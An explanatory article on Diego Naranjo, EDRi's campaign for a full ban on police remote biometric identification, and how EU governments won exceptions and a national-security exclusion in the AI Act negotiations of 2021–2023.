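# Diego Naranjo, EDRi and the dispute with EU governments over police biometric surveillance

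## Who disagreed, and about what

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. While negotiating it between 2021 and 2023, the EU's institutions argued over whether it should ever let police identify people in public spaces by their faces or other bodily features, and whether it should bind security services at all. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital-rights organisations, campaigned for a complete ban on such identification. France and a number of other governments wanted exceptions for the police and national security kept outside the law. The compromise of December 2023 bans live facial recognition by police in principle, with exceptions that EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) describes as wide.

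Diego Naranjo was EDRi's Head of Policy from September 2019 to January 2024, which covers the whole negotiation up to that compromise.

### Naranjo's job at EDRi

Naranjo is a Spanish lawyer who practised in Spain and co-founded Grupo 17 de Marzo, an Andalusian human rights organisation, before moving to Brussels. He also worked at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the Free Software Foundation Europe, according to EDRi's notice of his promotion. *Diego Naranjo*, a conference biography from re:publica, also lists a master's degree in human rights from Venice. He joined EDRi in October 2014 as a policy advisor and spent the next five years mainly on data protection, privacy and copyright.

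Naranjo's promotion to Head of Policy in 2019 made him a coordinator. According to the notice, the new Head of Policy would design and carry out EDRi's plan of action, keep the policy team's work in line with the organisation's aims, and support its member groups. In the farewell post that EDRi (2023) published, Naranjo described the job similarly, as drawing up work plans, deciding priorities among a "tsunami" of EU digital laws, and speaking for EDRi before policy-makers. The small team had five permanent senior advisors, who covered subjects from encryption to online platforms and relied on the expertise of more than fifty members, affiliates and observers.

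Others therefore did the day-to-day work on the AI Act. Sarah Chander led EDRi's work on the Act as a whole and Ella Jakubowska led on biometrics, according to the author notes to their *European Parliament on AI Act*. In the European AI & Society Fund's 2023 *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*, Jakubowska named an outright ban on harmful biometric surveillance as her priority. She said she had been fighting for it since joining EDRi three and a half years earlier, and that many people had told EDRi at the start that it was asking for the impossible.

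Naranjo's known statements on facial recognition date from 2020 and 2021. One of the fullest is an Equal Times interview from August 2020, *The “normalisation of mass surveillance” could pose a threat to social mobilisation*. In it he called for the EU and national governments to ban facial recognition in public spaces, including stations and shopping centres as well as streets and squares. Where a government's surveillance measures were neither necessary nor proportionate, he wanted the EU to open infringement proceedings, the procedure by which the Commission takes a member state to court for breaking EU law. He said the "most modest success" would be for no new systems to be installed and the existing ones to be removed. The interview appeared about eight months before the Commission published its draft of the AI Act, so it shows what Naranjo wanted from governments in general but does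 not address the clauses they later negotiated.

His signed work from the following period deals with a related subject, the surveillance of private messages. In July 2021 he signed a joint letter defending encryption against the head of Europol, the EU's police agency; the letter appears in FIDH's *We need more protection from government surveillance* (2021). Six months later, in *Online surveillance thrives when fear takes over*, Naranjo (2022) attacked the Commission's plans to let companies scan people's chats for images of child abuse. Its principle that police may not watch everyone "just in case" would apply equally to cameras, but the article does not mention them.

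In 2023, the decisive year, the campaign's public statements came from Naranjo's colleagues and from coalitions. *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (EUbusiness, 2023) carried EDRi's statement on Parliament's vote that June, which quotes Jakubowska and Chander. EDRi and other organisations signed a letter to the member states, dated 29 November and published by Amnesty International (2023), asking governments not to make the Act "an enabler of mass and discriminatory surveillance". Naranjo helped to set EDRi's priorities, and to that extent the campaign was also his. There is no known record of him arguing the point in person with any minister, French or otherwise.

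Naranjo announced his departure on 12 December 2023, a few days after negotiators had struck the deal on the AI Act, and left on 12 January 2024. Nothing in his farewell post links the two. He does not mention the deal, refers to artificial intelligence only once, as a field in which EDRi had built coalitions, and looks forward to "some peace and quiet" after nine years. By March 2024 EDRi was introducing Jakubowska as the new Head of Policy. Naranjo now works as an independent expert, according to Social Europe.

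### What the cameras do

The dispute centres on systems that carry out *remote biometric identification*. A camera films whoever passes, and software converts each face into a template, a numerical description that it compares with the templates in a database, such as a police watchlist. When two templates are similar enough, the system reports a match. The Commission's draft defined such a system as one that identifies people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, without its user knowing beforehand whether the person sought will be there. *Facial Recognition* (2021), a workshop paper by Theodore Christakis's AI-Regulation group, reprints the relevant passages of the draft.

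Unlocking a phone with a face uses much of the same technology for a different task, called verification. The phone compares the user's face with one stored template, the owner's, and the data need never leave the device. Engineers call verification one-to-one matching and identification one-to-many matching. Jakubowska, who wrote EDRi's guide for lawmakers, *Remote biometric identification* (2023), thought "many-to-many" described a street camera better, because the system has to scan every passer-by even when the police are looking for one person. Phone unlocking was never in dispute, since the Commission proposed no restrictions on it and EDRi accepted it as long as the user freely consents and the data stay secure.

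"Remote" was harder to define, because no particular distance makes a system remote. EDRi's guide compares two airports. At one, a traveller who has registered in advance walks up to a kiosk that scans only that traveller. At the other, ceiling cameras are used to find anyone who has *not* registered, which requires scanning everybody. EDRi counted only the ceiling cameras as remote. It proposed that the legal test should be whether a system can scan several people at once, some of whom might not know about it.

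Most of the later bargaining was about when the biometric comparison takes place. *Real-time* identification works on live images. In a September 2021 presentation to national delegates, Commission official Kilian Gross gave the example of police capturing all the faces in a town square and checking them against their database on the spot. *Retrospective* identification, which EU documents call "post", works on recordings. Gross's *AI Act proposal* (2021) gave the example of analysing selected footage to find offenders after the G20 summit in Hamburg. The draft did not let police avoid the rules for live use by adding a short delay, but it did not specify how long a delay had to be before the use no longer counted as live.

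The Commission considered live use more serious than retrospective use because its effect is immediate and officers have little chance to check or correct a result. EDRi saw no meaningful difference between the two for people's rights. By EDRi's account, retrospective use is far more common, so a ban on live identification alone would leave most police use of the technology in place.

*Algorithmic video surveillance* is software that analyses camera images to detect set events, such as crowding or an abandoned bag, without identifying anyone. Because it doesn't compare people with a database, it falls outside the definition of remote biometric identification, and a ban on remote biometric identification would not cover it. France authorised it in 2023 for the Paris Olympics. The campaign coalition to which EDRi belongs nonetheless titled its article on the French law *France becomes the first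 European country to legalise biometric surveillance*, and Jakubowska placed such software on the same "spectrum" as facial recognition. EDRi's term, *biometric mass surveillance*, covers any untargeted biometric monitoring of people in public spaces. This campaigning term is broader than the legal one, so a politician who denies having legalised facial recognition and an activist who says that biometric surveillance is now legal may be talking about the same statute.

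### How a trilogue works

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit, then work out their amendments separately. In the Council, a text passes from specialist working parties to Coreper, the committee of the states' ambassadors, and then to the ministers, whose common position is called a general approach.

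When Parliament has a position too, its negotiators meet with the Council's and the Commission behind closed doors, in meetings called trilogues. According to a footnote in Amnesty International's *Civil society AI Act trilogues statement* (2023), the purpose is to reach a provisional agreement that both Parliament and Council can accept. Each must then adopt the text by a formal vote, so either can block it. Outside groups do not take part. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe’s AI Bulletin*, the newsletter of a digital-rights organisation, called the process opaque, with little room for consulting civil society.

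### Three opening positions

**The Commission, April 2021.** The draft prohibited police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, and then allowed it for three purposes:

- the search for a missing child, or for another particular person who may have fallen victim to a crime;
- the protection of people from a terrorist attack, or from some other definite, serious and immediate danger to their lives or physical safety;
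- the search for suspects in any of 32 kinds of offence, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least three years.

The 32 kinds of offence come from the European Arrest Warrant, the EU's system for handing over suspects between states. They include murder and terrorism, but also swindling and product piracy. Because the three-year threshold depends on national criminal law, the same offence could justify live facial recognition in one country but not in another.

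Each use needed permission from a court or an independent administrative authority, although in an emergency the police could start without it and request it afterwards. The exceptions were also optional, since police could use live identification only if their country passed a law permitting it.

The ban also covered only the use of these systems, not their sale. It applied only to law enforcement, so it did not cover a Danish football club that scanned faces at its stadium to keep out banned supporters, another of Gross's examples. Retrospective identification stayed legal as a "high-risk" use, subject to technical checks, record-keeping and human oversight. Each member state could decide whether public authorities that broke the rules would be fined.

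In December 2022, the governments in the Council kept this structure and widened the exceptions. According to Ceraulo and Reis, their text added exceptions for threats to critical infrastructure and health, and let police use live identification to investigate any offence that carries a sentence of at least five years. It also excluded border-control areas from the definition of a public space and exempted police and migration authorities from registering their AI systems in the EU's public register.

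The other change concerned security services. Gross had told delegates in 2021 that "law enforcement" did not include national security, so this ban already did not cover intelligence work. The general approach excluded national security, defence and military purposes from the entire Act, according to the Council of the EU's *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022). Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exclusion to the will of a number of member states.

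An exclusion of this kind frees an agency from all obligations under the AI Act, though other laws may still apply. Police who rely on an exception still have to show that they meet its conditions and get permission.

The governments disagreed among themselves. Germany attached the *Statement by Germany* (2022) to the minutes, supporting the text but asking for improvements. EDRi's guide reports dissent from Germany and, less certainly, from Austria.

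The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It removed all three exceptions and extended the ban on live identification from the police to every user. It also banned retrospective identification, except where police are prosecuting a serious crime and a judge has authorised the search, according to Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It added a ban on biometric categorisation, which uses biometric data to sort people by traits such as race, religion or political opinion. The summary mentions no exclusion for national security.

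| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned, with wider exceptions | Banned |
| Suspects police may look for live | 32 kinds of offence, maximum sentence of three years or more | Also any offence carrying five years or more | None |
| Identification from recordings | Allowed as high-risk | Allowed as high-risk | Banned, except for serious crimes with a judge's authorisation |
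| National security | Outside the police ban | Outside the whole Act | No exclusion in the official summary |

Parliament was more closely divided over biometrics than the large majority for the whole text suggested. The centre-right European People's Party had tried to bring back exceptions for live identification, but the chamber rejected its amendments, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric identification*. Ceraulo and Reis judged Parliament's agreement "still tenuous" and expected the Council to press on this point.

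EDRi welcomed the vote but wanted a broader ban than Parliament did. It demanded that no one be allowed to use remote identification in public spaces, live or from recordings, with no exceptions. No institution was going to argue for that in the trilogues, which began that same evening, so the most EDRi could realistically hope for was that Parliament's negotiators would hold to their text.

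## The case Naranjo and EDRi made for a full ban

EDRi published its case for a ban, *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, on 13 May 2020, eleven months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Jakubowska was the lead author and Naranjo the co-lead author. In a white paper on AI three months before EDRi's paper, the Commission had suggested treating facial recognition as "high risk", which would have allowed its use subject to checks. Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) rejected that approach, writing that the Commission should no more "risk-assess" biometric mass surveillance than it would genocide or torture.

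### The 2020 paper

Jakubowska and Naranjo defined mass surveillance as any monitoring of people that is indiscriminate or general, and does not target a specific individual. The definition applies regardless of operator or technology, so it can cover a supermarket's monitoring of its customers or a team of police officers watching footage without any software. A system that tells people apart without learning their names also counts. They considered all mass surveillance unlawful, including any police search that fits the definition.

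Naranjo and EDRi took their legal test from Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under that article, a government may limit a right such as privacy only if the limit is provided for by law, preserves the essence of the right, is necessary for a legitimate aim, and is proportionate to that aim. A limit is necessary only if no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim.

The paper applies this test to a facial recognition trial at the Ampère high school in Marseille. The regional authority wanted to control who entered the school, an aim the paper accepts as legitimate. But identity badges would have served the same purpose, so scanning faces was unnecessary, and collecting children's biometric data just to manage a school entrance was disproportionate. Pupils also could not freely consent, given the authority's power over them. The French data-protection regulator, CNIL, and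 a court in Marseille had already found the trial illegal.

It is harder to name a less intrusive alternative to scanning on a street than at a school gate, because badges can't help police find a fugitive in a crowd. Jakubowska and Naranjo maintained that untargeted scanning is never the least intrusive option. They also argued that it violates the essence of privacy, which no government may infringe for any reason. In its 2015 *Schrems* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice had held that general access by the authorities to the content of people's communications compromises that essence. Jakubowska and Naranjo thought the same was "undoubtedly" true of collecting biometric data indiscriminately.

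This argument stretches the case law. In 2014 the same court had struck down a law requiring companies to store records of everyone's communications, but found that the law left the essence of privacy intact because the records excluded the content of messages. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote. Neither judgment settles whether a face scanned in public is closer to the content of a message or to a phone record.

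The authors concluded that biometric mass surveillance was already illegal, but they wanted a new ban because enforcement had failed. Data-protection authorities lacked money and political backing, and deployments had gone ahead despite their objections.

They listed discrimination among the harms. Facial recognition made more errors with people of colour, especially women, which could lead to repeated false identifications. They argued that better software would not solve this, and that technology with 100% accuracy "can be even worse", because it would make the police more effective at singling out groups they already watch closely.

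They also warned of function creep, in which authorities adopt a system for one purpose and then use it for others. Their example was the bulk collection of communications records, which states introduced to find terrorists and later extended to crimes such as burglary. As authorities link more databases, they can identify people in old footage and reconstruct their past movements.

The authors counted at least 15 European countries that had experimented with such technology in public spaces: the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden in the EU, and Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom outside it. The count includes trials and does not separate police from other users, so it does not show how many police forces used the technology routinely.

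The paper ends with six demands:

- Member states should halt all biometric processing in public spaces that could amount to mass surveillance.
- They should disclose every existing and planned system.
- They should abandon laws that would permit such systems, and allow only proportionate "targeted identification checks".
- The Commission should make sure that EU money no longer pays for them.
- It should review existing EU laws on biometrics.
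- It should bring about an immediate and indefinite ban, if necessary by taking governments to court.

Naranjo said in a statement accompanying the paper that accepting these systems meant accepting that cameras would record people's faces and bodies "as if we were in a perpetual police lineup" (EUbusiness, *Civil society calls for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in Europe*, 2020). His complaint was that the cameras permanently treated everybody as a suspect, without the grounds for suspicion that police have in an ordinary lineup.

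The comparison fits less well where a system deletes faces that don't match. EDRi and its allies addressed this point two years later in their *Joint civil society recommendations for an EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). They cited the Italian data-protection authority, which regards such scanning as mass surveillance even if the operator quickly deletes the data of people not on the watchlist. Their reason was that people behave differently when they know a camera may scan them.

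### Strikes, protests and the chilling effect

Naranjo had applied that reasoning to workers in June 2021, in an article written with Oliver Roethig, regional secretary of the trade-union federation UNI Europa. EDRi republished it as *Workplace, public space* (2021). Naranjo and Roethig imagined a protest outside a company's headquarters, where the firm could use its security cameras for union-busting and software could mark out "troublemakers". At a street march, police could quickly identify the leaders, their supporters and even the reporters covering it.

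The *chilling effect* happens before any of this. Suppose a worker is thinking of joining the protest and sees a camera. She doesn't know whether it recognises faces or whether her employer will ever see the result, but she knows that staying at home carries no risk. If enough people reason like this, the protest shrinks without the system having identified anyone. Naranjo and Roethig feared that many workers would "choose to stay put rather than become visible", and they considered strikes and street protests the main way workers win rights.

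Jakubowska and Naranjo had found the same idea in a 1983 judgment of the German Constitutional Court on the national census. The court reasoned that someone who expects the state to record attendance at a meeting may decide not to go, and that democracy suffers when citizens refrain from taking part.

The court's reasoning and the article's scenarios don't measure how many people stay away. Naranjo and Roethig mentioned real surveillance by Amazon, but it involved private Facebook groups and Covid-19 health tracking, not street cameras. The 2020 paper stated as fact that mass surveillance "prevents people from exercising their political and civil rights", but it also gave no figures.

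On 21 June 2021, five days after EDRi republished the article, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) issued a joint opinion on the draft AI Act. The EDPB brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions. They called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people's faces, gait, voice or other features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context" (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). They could not see how the practice would ever meet the tests of necessity and proportionality. They also thought that identifying people from recordings of a political protest would be likely to deter others from protesting.

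This was the most authoritative support EDRi received, since these regulators apply data-protection law every day. However, they could only advise, because neither body can write or amend laws, as Meyer (2021) pointed out in *Europe's privacy regulators call for a ban on facial recognition*.

### Why EDRi rejected narrow exceptions

The Commission's draft allowed live identification for three purposes, such as finding a missing child. EDRi objected that the cameras would scan just as many people however narrow the purpose. To find one missing child, the software has to check the face of everyone who passes the cameras.

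The EDPB and EDPS warned that the number of suspects would "almost always" be high enough to justify using the systems continuously. This is plausible because the draft lists 32 kinds of offence, and the police in a large city are always looking for somebody wanted for one of them.

Police also can't equip a railway station after a child has disappeared, so even a rarely used power requires cameras, software and a watchlist to be ready all year. In the November 2023 article *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*, Jakubowska argued that authorities would use the exceptions to justify "near-permanent use" of this infrastructure. Once it exists, authorities can decide to use it for a new purpose with little new hardware.

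The Metropolitan Police tested fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, and then kept them for regular use, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. This is a partial example because the cameras' purpose, catching wanted people, stayed the same.

EDRi's last argument was a legal one, that a ban with exceptions shows governments which uses they may legalise. EDRi and its allies therefore called the draft "more of a blueprint for biometric mass surveillance" than a limit on it. Jakubowska cited Serbia, whose government had twice used the draft's exceptions to try to legalise thousands of facial recognition cameras. But Serbia is not an EU member, and a government that wants such cameras might have found other wording. Within the EU, each country could choose whether to adopt the exceptions, so the draft alone would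 not have put any cameras into use. EDRi answered that even a small exception is "like drilling a hole in a bucket".

### False alarms

Scanning everyone also causes more mistakes. To use invented figures, if police were looking for one person among 100,000 passing through a station, software that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would flag about 100 people who weren't wanted.

- False alerts: 99,999 × 0.001, or about 100.
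- True alerts: one at most, and none if the person stays away or the software misses them.

An officer who responds to an alert then has about a 1% chance of stopping the right person, even though the software wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent passers-by. This happens because the target is so rare, and it happens in any search for one person in a large crowd unless the error rate is tiny.

Error rates can now be very low. The Metropolitan Police reported that more than three million people walked past its cameras in 2025, and that the cameras produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the force's rate as 0.0003%. At that rate, the imaginary crowd of 100,000 would produce 0.3 false alerts on average. Eight of the ten false alerts in the report the BBC covered involved Black people. The police said the sample was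 too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

London's police also search for many people at a time rather than one named suspect. On 6 January 2026 in Ilford, they compared about 18,000 faces with a watchlist of 16,843 people and got 12 alerts, all of them correct, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). A long watchlist makes true alerts more likely. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in June 2026.

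The false-alarm argument is weaker than it was in 2020, when Jakubowska and Naranjo could cite trials with "extremely high error rates", but their main objection never depended on it. The software at the London stations made almost no mistakes, yet it checked a third of a million faces without finding anyone.

### Is a search for one suspect mass surveillance?

A defender of exceptions can say that EDRi has misdescribed the search. A judge approves it for one named suspect, and the system deletes everyone else's facial data within moments. On this view, the search looks like a targeted measure, comparable to a wiretap, which also records innocent people who call the suspect.

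The 2020 paper partly supports this objection. Jakubowska and Naranjo did not rule out targeted biometric surveillance by the police. They would have required a clear law, reasonable suspicion that a particular person was involved in a serious crime, and authorisation by a judge or an independent authority. They also wanted rules for destroying data on people who were not the target, which makes sense only if a permitted search may capture bystanders.

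By 2022 EDRi and its allies had argued that remote identification "fundamentally precludes warranted, targeted use against specific individuals only". A judge can name one person in an order, but the camera has to scan everyone who comes into view. A wiretap is only partly comparable, because it picks up people who were in contact with the suspect, while a street camera picks up anyone who walks past. On judicial approval, Jakubowska argued that safeguards could do little to stop people "having to look over their shoulder".

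EDRi is right about what live camera systems do. The disagreement is over whether a momentary scan, followed by deletion, seriously interferes with the rights of the people scanned. The EU's data-protection authorities thought it did. In 2026 a British court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition was lawful, and the force said the judgment recognised its checks on proportionality. That court does not apply the EU Charter, so its ruling doesn't settle the question for the EU, but it shows that judges can accept such scanning when safeguards are in place.

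EDRi's reply is weaker for recordings. Police with a crime-scene picture of a suspect can compare that one face with a database of known offenders without checking anyone else in the footage. For recordings, EDRi stressed a different danger, that stored footage lets the authorities "turn back the clock" and find out whom a journalist met or who sought reproductive healthcare. A judge can guard against that by refusing improper requests, a safeguard Parliament relied on in its position of June 2023.

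### The demands put to governments in 2023

EDRi took the stricter position into the trilogues. On 12 July 2023, 150 organisations appealed to Parliament, the Council and the Commission, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023). EDRi was one of the 13 groups that drafted their statement, which Amnesty International published as *EU Trilogues*. The statement repeated EDRi's demand for a full ban "without exception". It also asked the institutions to reject the Council's national-security exclusion, remove the exceptions the Council had added for police and migration authorities, and make these authorities register their high-risk systems publicly.

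The statement left out some of the 2020 demands. It did not mention EU funding for biometric projects, for instance, and concentrated on what negotiators could write into the Act.

The letter of 29 November went only to the governments, a week before the trilogue of 6 December. EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023) lists 16 signatory organisations, though the copy in Access Now's *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) lists 15. The signatories told the governments that partial bans were likely to "legitimise rather than limit" the worst practices, which summarised EDRi's argument about exceptions. They added that a blanket national-security exclusion would give authorities a loophole for policing and border control as well.

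On 8 December, during the final negotiation, EDRi (2023) published another open letter, from 70 organisations. The organisations accused member states of pushing to allow mass biometric surveillance in public spaces and warned that the Council's proposals would give police "a green light" to use it.

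## The governments' case for exceptions, and what they obtained

The governments' case for exceptions began with the duty to protect life. It is strongest when a child has been abducted. The police have a photograph and perhaps a few hours, and officers watching screens at several stations could easily miss one face. The EU Charter protects the right to life as well as privacy, so a government could answer EDRi's necessity test by arguing that no less intrusive measure would search those stations in time.

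The final Act adopts this reasoning. *Recital 33*, an explanatory passage of the Act that the European Commission reproduces online, accepts live identification for much the same three purposes as the 2021 draft: finding victims, averting threats to life and catching suspects. It adds that requiring the suspected crime to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years helps ensure that the crime is serious enough.

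Governments also pointed to safeguards. In October 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, sent the other governments' ambassadors a note on a possible compromise, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). It suggested that only a court should authorise live identification. States might also have to report how long each system ran, how many people were on the watchlist, roughly how many passers-by it affected and how often it made mistakes. Judges can prevent the near-permanent use that Jakubowska predicted if they refuse some requests or narrow them, for example to one station for six hours.

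The argument about national security concerned the EU's powers, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act's *Recital 24*, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, relies on that article. On this view, the governments had never given the EU authority over their intelligence services, so they were not asking for a concession.

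### What each government asked for

The governments were blunter in private. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 internal documents, including minutes of Coreper, the ambassadors' committee. On 18 November 2022, less than three weeks before the Council adopted its position, France's representative told the committee that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". According to the journalists, France wanted it to cover any authority acting for national security, not only the military.

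A year later France turned to biometric categorisation, which Parliament wanted to ban. In a note of 24 November 2023, France said it was "very important to preserve the possibility of searching for a person" who expresses a religious belief or political opinion, for instance by wearing a badge or accessory. The person would have to be involved in violent extremism or present a terrorist risk. This is much narrower than a general power to sort people by belief, but software that looks for a badge in a crowd also picks out everyone who wears it lawfully. EDRi's objection to searching everybody for the sake of one suspect therefore applies here too.

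France's delegation also made an economic argument on 15 November 2023, warning that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the EU did not permit wider use of the technology. This concern is relevant to industrial policy, but not to whether a particular police search is justified.

Other governments had their own priorities, as the documents that Maggiore and colleagues obtained show:

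| Request | Governments |
|---|---|
| Keep national security outside the Act | France in November 2022; later also Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden |
| Let police look for suspects in more kinds of crime | France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary, in late November 2023 |
| Exempt prisons and border zones from any ban | Greece, on 29 November 2023 |
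| Avoid extending bans to law enforcement | Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia, on 29 November 2023 |
| Avoid a complete ban on predictive policing, which uses software to forecast who will commit crimes | Spain in October 2023; Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland a month later |

Only France, Italy, Bulgaria and Hungary appear in both of the first two rows. Denmark's ambassador said that a ban should be proportionate and apply only where there was a risk of discrimination, so the country's position was more qualified than a simple refusal.

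Germany is not in the table. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, its government had called for a general ban on biometric mass surveillance but did not persuade most member states. In November 2022 more than 20 civil society groups reminded the German government of a promise on the subject in its coalition agreement. But the Council of the EU records that the vote on its position a month later was unanimous, so Germany supported that position, including the exceptions.

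### The December 2023 negotiation

The Spanish note of October proposed that Parliament accept fewer new bans in return for narrower exceptions for live identification, for example by cutting the list of offences from 32 to 16. The uses Parliament had wanted to ban would become "high-risk", with added safeguards. A further draft in November set the threshold at crimes carrying a maximum sentence of at least five years, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade off for prohibitions*.

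The final trilogue began on 6 December. Spain wanted a deal before the 2024 European elections, in which many expected the far right to gain, and before Hungary took over the Council presidency. The negotiators spent the night on other matters. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that the talks turned to the prohibitions only at six in the morning, when everyone was exhausted.

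During these talks the Council presented a text headed "final deal", which Henning published in full in *The Member States' Wish List*. Citing reports by the news site Euractiv, Henning wrote that Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal on Parliament's negotiating team, supported the Council's demands at least for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, whose party governed in Madrid. Brando Benifei, Parliament's chief negotiator and also a Social Democrat, opposed them. Parliament's team eventually agreed on counter-demands with more prohibitions.

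The institutions reached a political agreement on 8 December, after more than 36 hours of talks, the first 22 of them without a break. *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), by ECNL, a civil-society law centre allied with EDRi, accused the presidency of pressing a sleepless Parliament to accept far-reaching compromises that preparatory meetings had never discussed. This accusation is only partly convincing, because the October note already contained much of the leaked text and Spain had intended to raise its ideas with Parliament at the trilogue of 24 October. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because the public could not see which concessions were traded for which.

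### From the leaked proposal to the law

The leak makes it possible to compare what the governments asked for that week with *Regulation 2024/1689*, the Act as adopted.

| | Council's leaked proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live searches for victims | Victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation | The same, plus missing persons |
| Live use against threats | Imminent danger to life; foreseeable terrorist attack | Essentially the same |
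| Live searches in criminal cases | Any person sought in connection with 19 kinds of offence | Suspects only, for 16 kinds of offence |
| Minimum for the maximum sentence | Four years | Four years |
| Who authorises live use | A court | A court or an independent administrative authority |
| Deadline for requesting authorisation in urgent cases | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Identification from recordings | High-risk; users notify the authorities | High-risk; police need authorisation for some searches |
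| Biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | Banned, unless the trait has a direct link to a specific crime or threat | Banned, with an exception for labelling or filtering images and for some police work |
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | The same |
| Express exclusions from the Act | Military and defence uses | Military, defence and national-security uses |

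Parliament did best on live identification, although it had lost the full ban. Computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods were in the leaked text but not in the European Commission's *Annex II*. "Environmental crime" stayed, without a definition. The leaked clause on criminal cases would have let police look for any "natural person", which could include a witness. The final wording, reproduced in *Article 5* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, limits the clause to suspects.

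If the authority refuses an urgent request, police must stop and delete all the data, including the images the system captured, according to the copy of Recital 35 published by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. The leaked text had required them to delete only the results. However, the Act is looser about who may authorise the search than the Council's own proposal, and it requires less reporting than Spain had suggested in October. The figures on watchlists, passers-by and errors had already been cut from the leaked text, so the public may learn how many requests the authorities approved but not how well the cameras worked.

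Parliament obtained an authorisation rule for searches of recordings, which the leaked proposal lacked, but the rule has a large exception. Article 26 of *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires police who search recordings for a particular suspect to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time, if they rely on objective facts linked to the offence. For example, if a shop camera films an unknown burglar, police can compare the face with their database without authorisation, but they need it to trace the burglar through the city's other recordings. Spain had suggested almost exactly this distinction in October.

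The example involves burglary because the rule covers any criminal offence. As ECNL noted at the time, Parliament's press release after the deal referred to suspects in serious crimes, but later drafting removed the word "serious". In January 2024, Bodoky (2024) already warned in *EU* that the current draft would give member states many more options for surveillance than Parliament had envisaged.

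The governments got everything they had asked for on emotion recognition. Parliament had wanted to ban it in policing and border control too, but the Act treats it only as high-risk there. On categorisation, the governments lost the clause about a "direct link" to a crime, which was closest to France's request, but gained the exception for labelling and filtering. Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police will be "free to use the systems" on any individual. The Act's wording is less clear, because one half of the exception covers only lawfully acquired images and the other refers briefly to categorising biometric data "in the area of law enforcement".

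The governments' greatest success was on national security, where France and its allies obtained more than the Council had proposed in the negotiations. In October Spain had proposed a simpler clause that would only have preserved the states' powers "in line with EU law". The leaked proposal said that the Act would not affect those powers, but expressly excluded only systems used "exclusively for military or defence purposes". The final text, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, adds national security to that exclusion.

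EDRi called the resulting law "largely disappointing" and its bans "full of holes". It saw the law as a potentially dystopian step towards legalising live facial recognition, which it said no EU country had explicitly allowed before. But it counted as gains that any country can still ban police use completely and that people can complain to a national authority about illegal use. It saw strong signs of support for a complete ban in Austria and Germany. EDRi also thought the EU had set an important precedent by accepting the principle of banning some uses of AI, despite opposition from industry and conservative politicians.

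### Does the exclusion free the police from EU law?

Maggiore and colleagues wrote that police with national-security concerns could now "freely" use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations. If that were right, a government could avoid the conditions for live identification by calling a protest a threat to national security.

The critics rely mainly on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice from 2020 and 2022 on customer data that French telecom companies had to retain. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, sets out the argument in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). In the 2020 case, *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court held that states escape EU law on grounds of national security only when they act entirely alone. If a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies. The AI Act, by contrast,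 excludes national-security uses "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the exclusion also covers private contractors doing such work. Vogiatzoglou thinks this arguably conflicts with the EU treaties as the Court reads them, and the treaties override ordinary EU laws.

A possible reply is that the Court was deciding how far existing EU rules on communications data reached, and that its ruling does not oblige lawmakers to give every new law the same scope. The EU may regulate less than the treaties allow. On that view, the exclusion could be valid even though the Court would not have inferred it. No court has yet decided the point.

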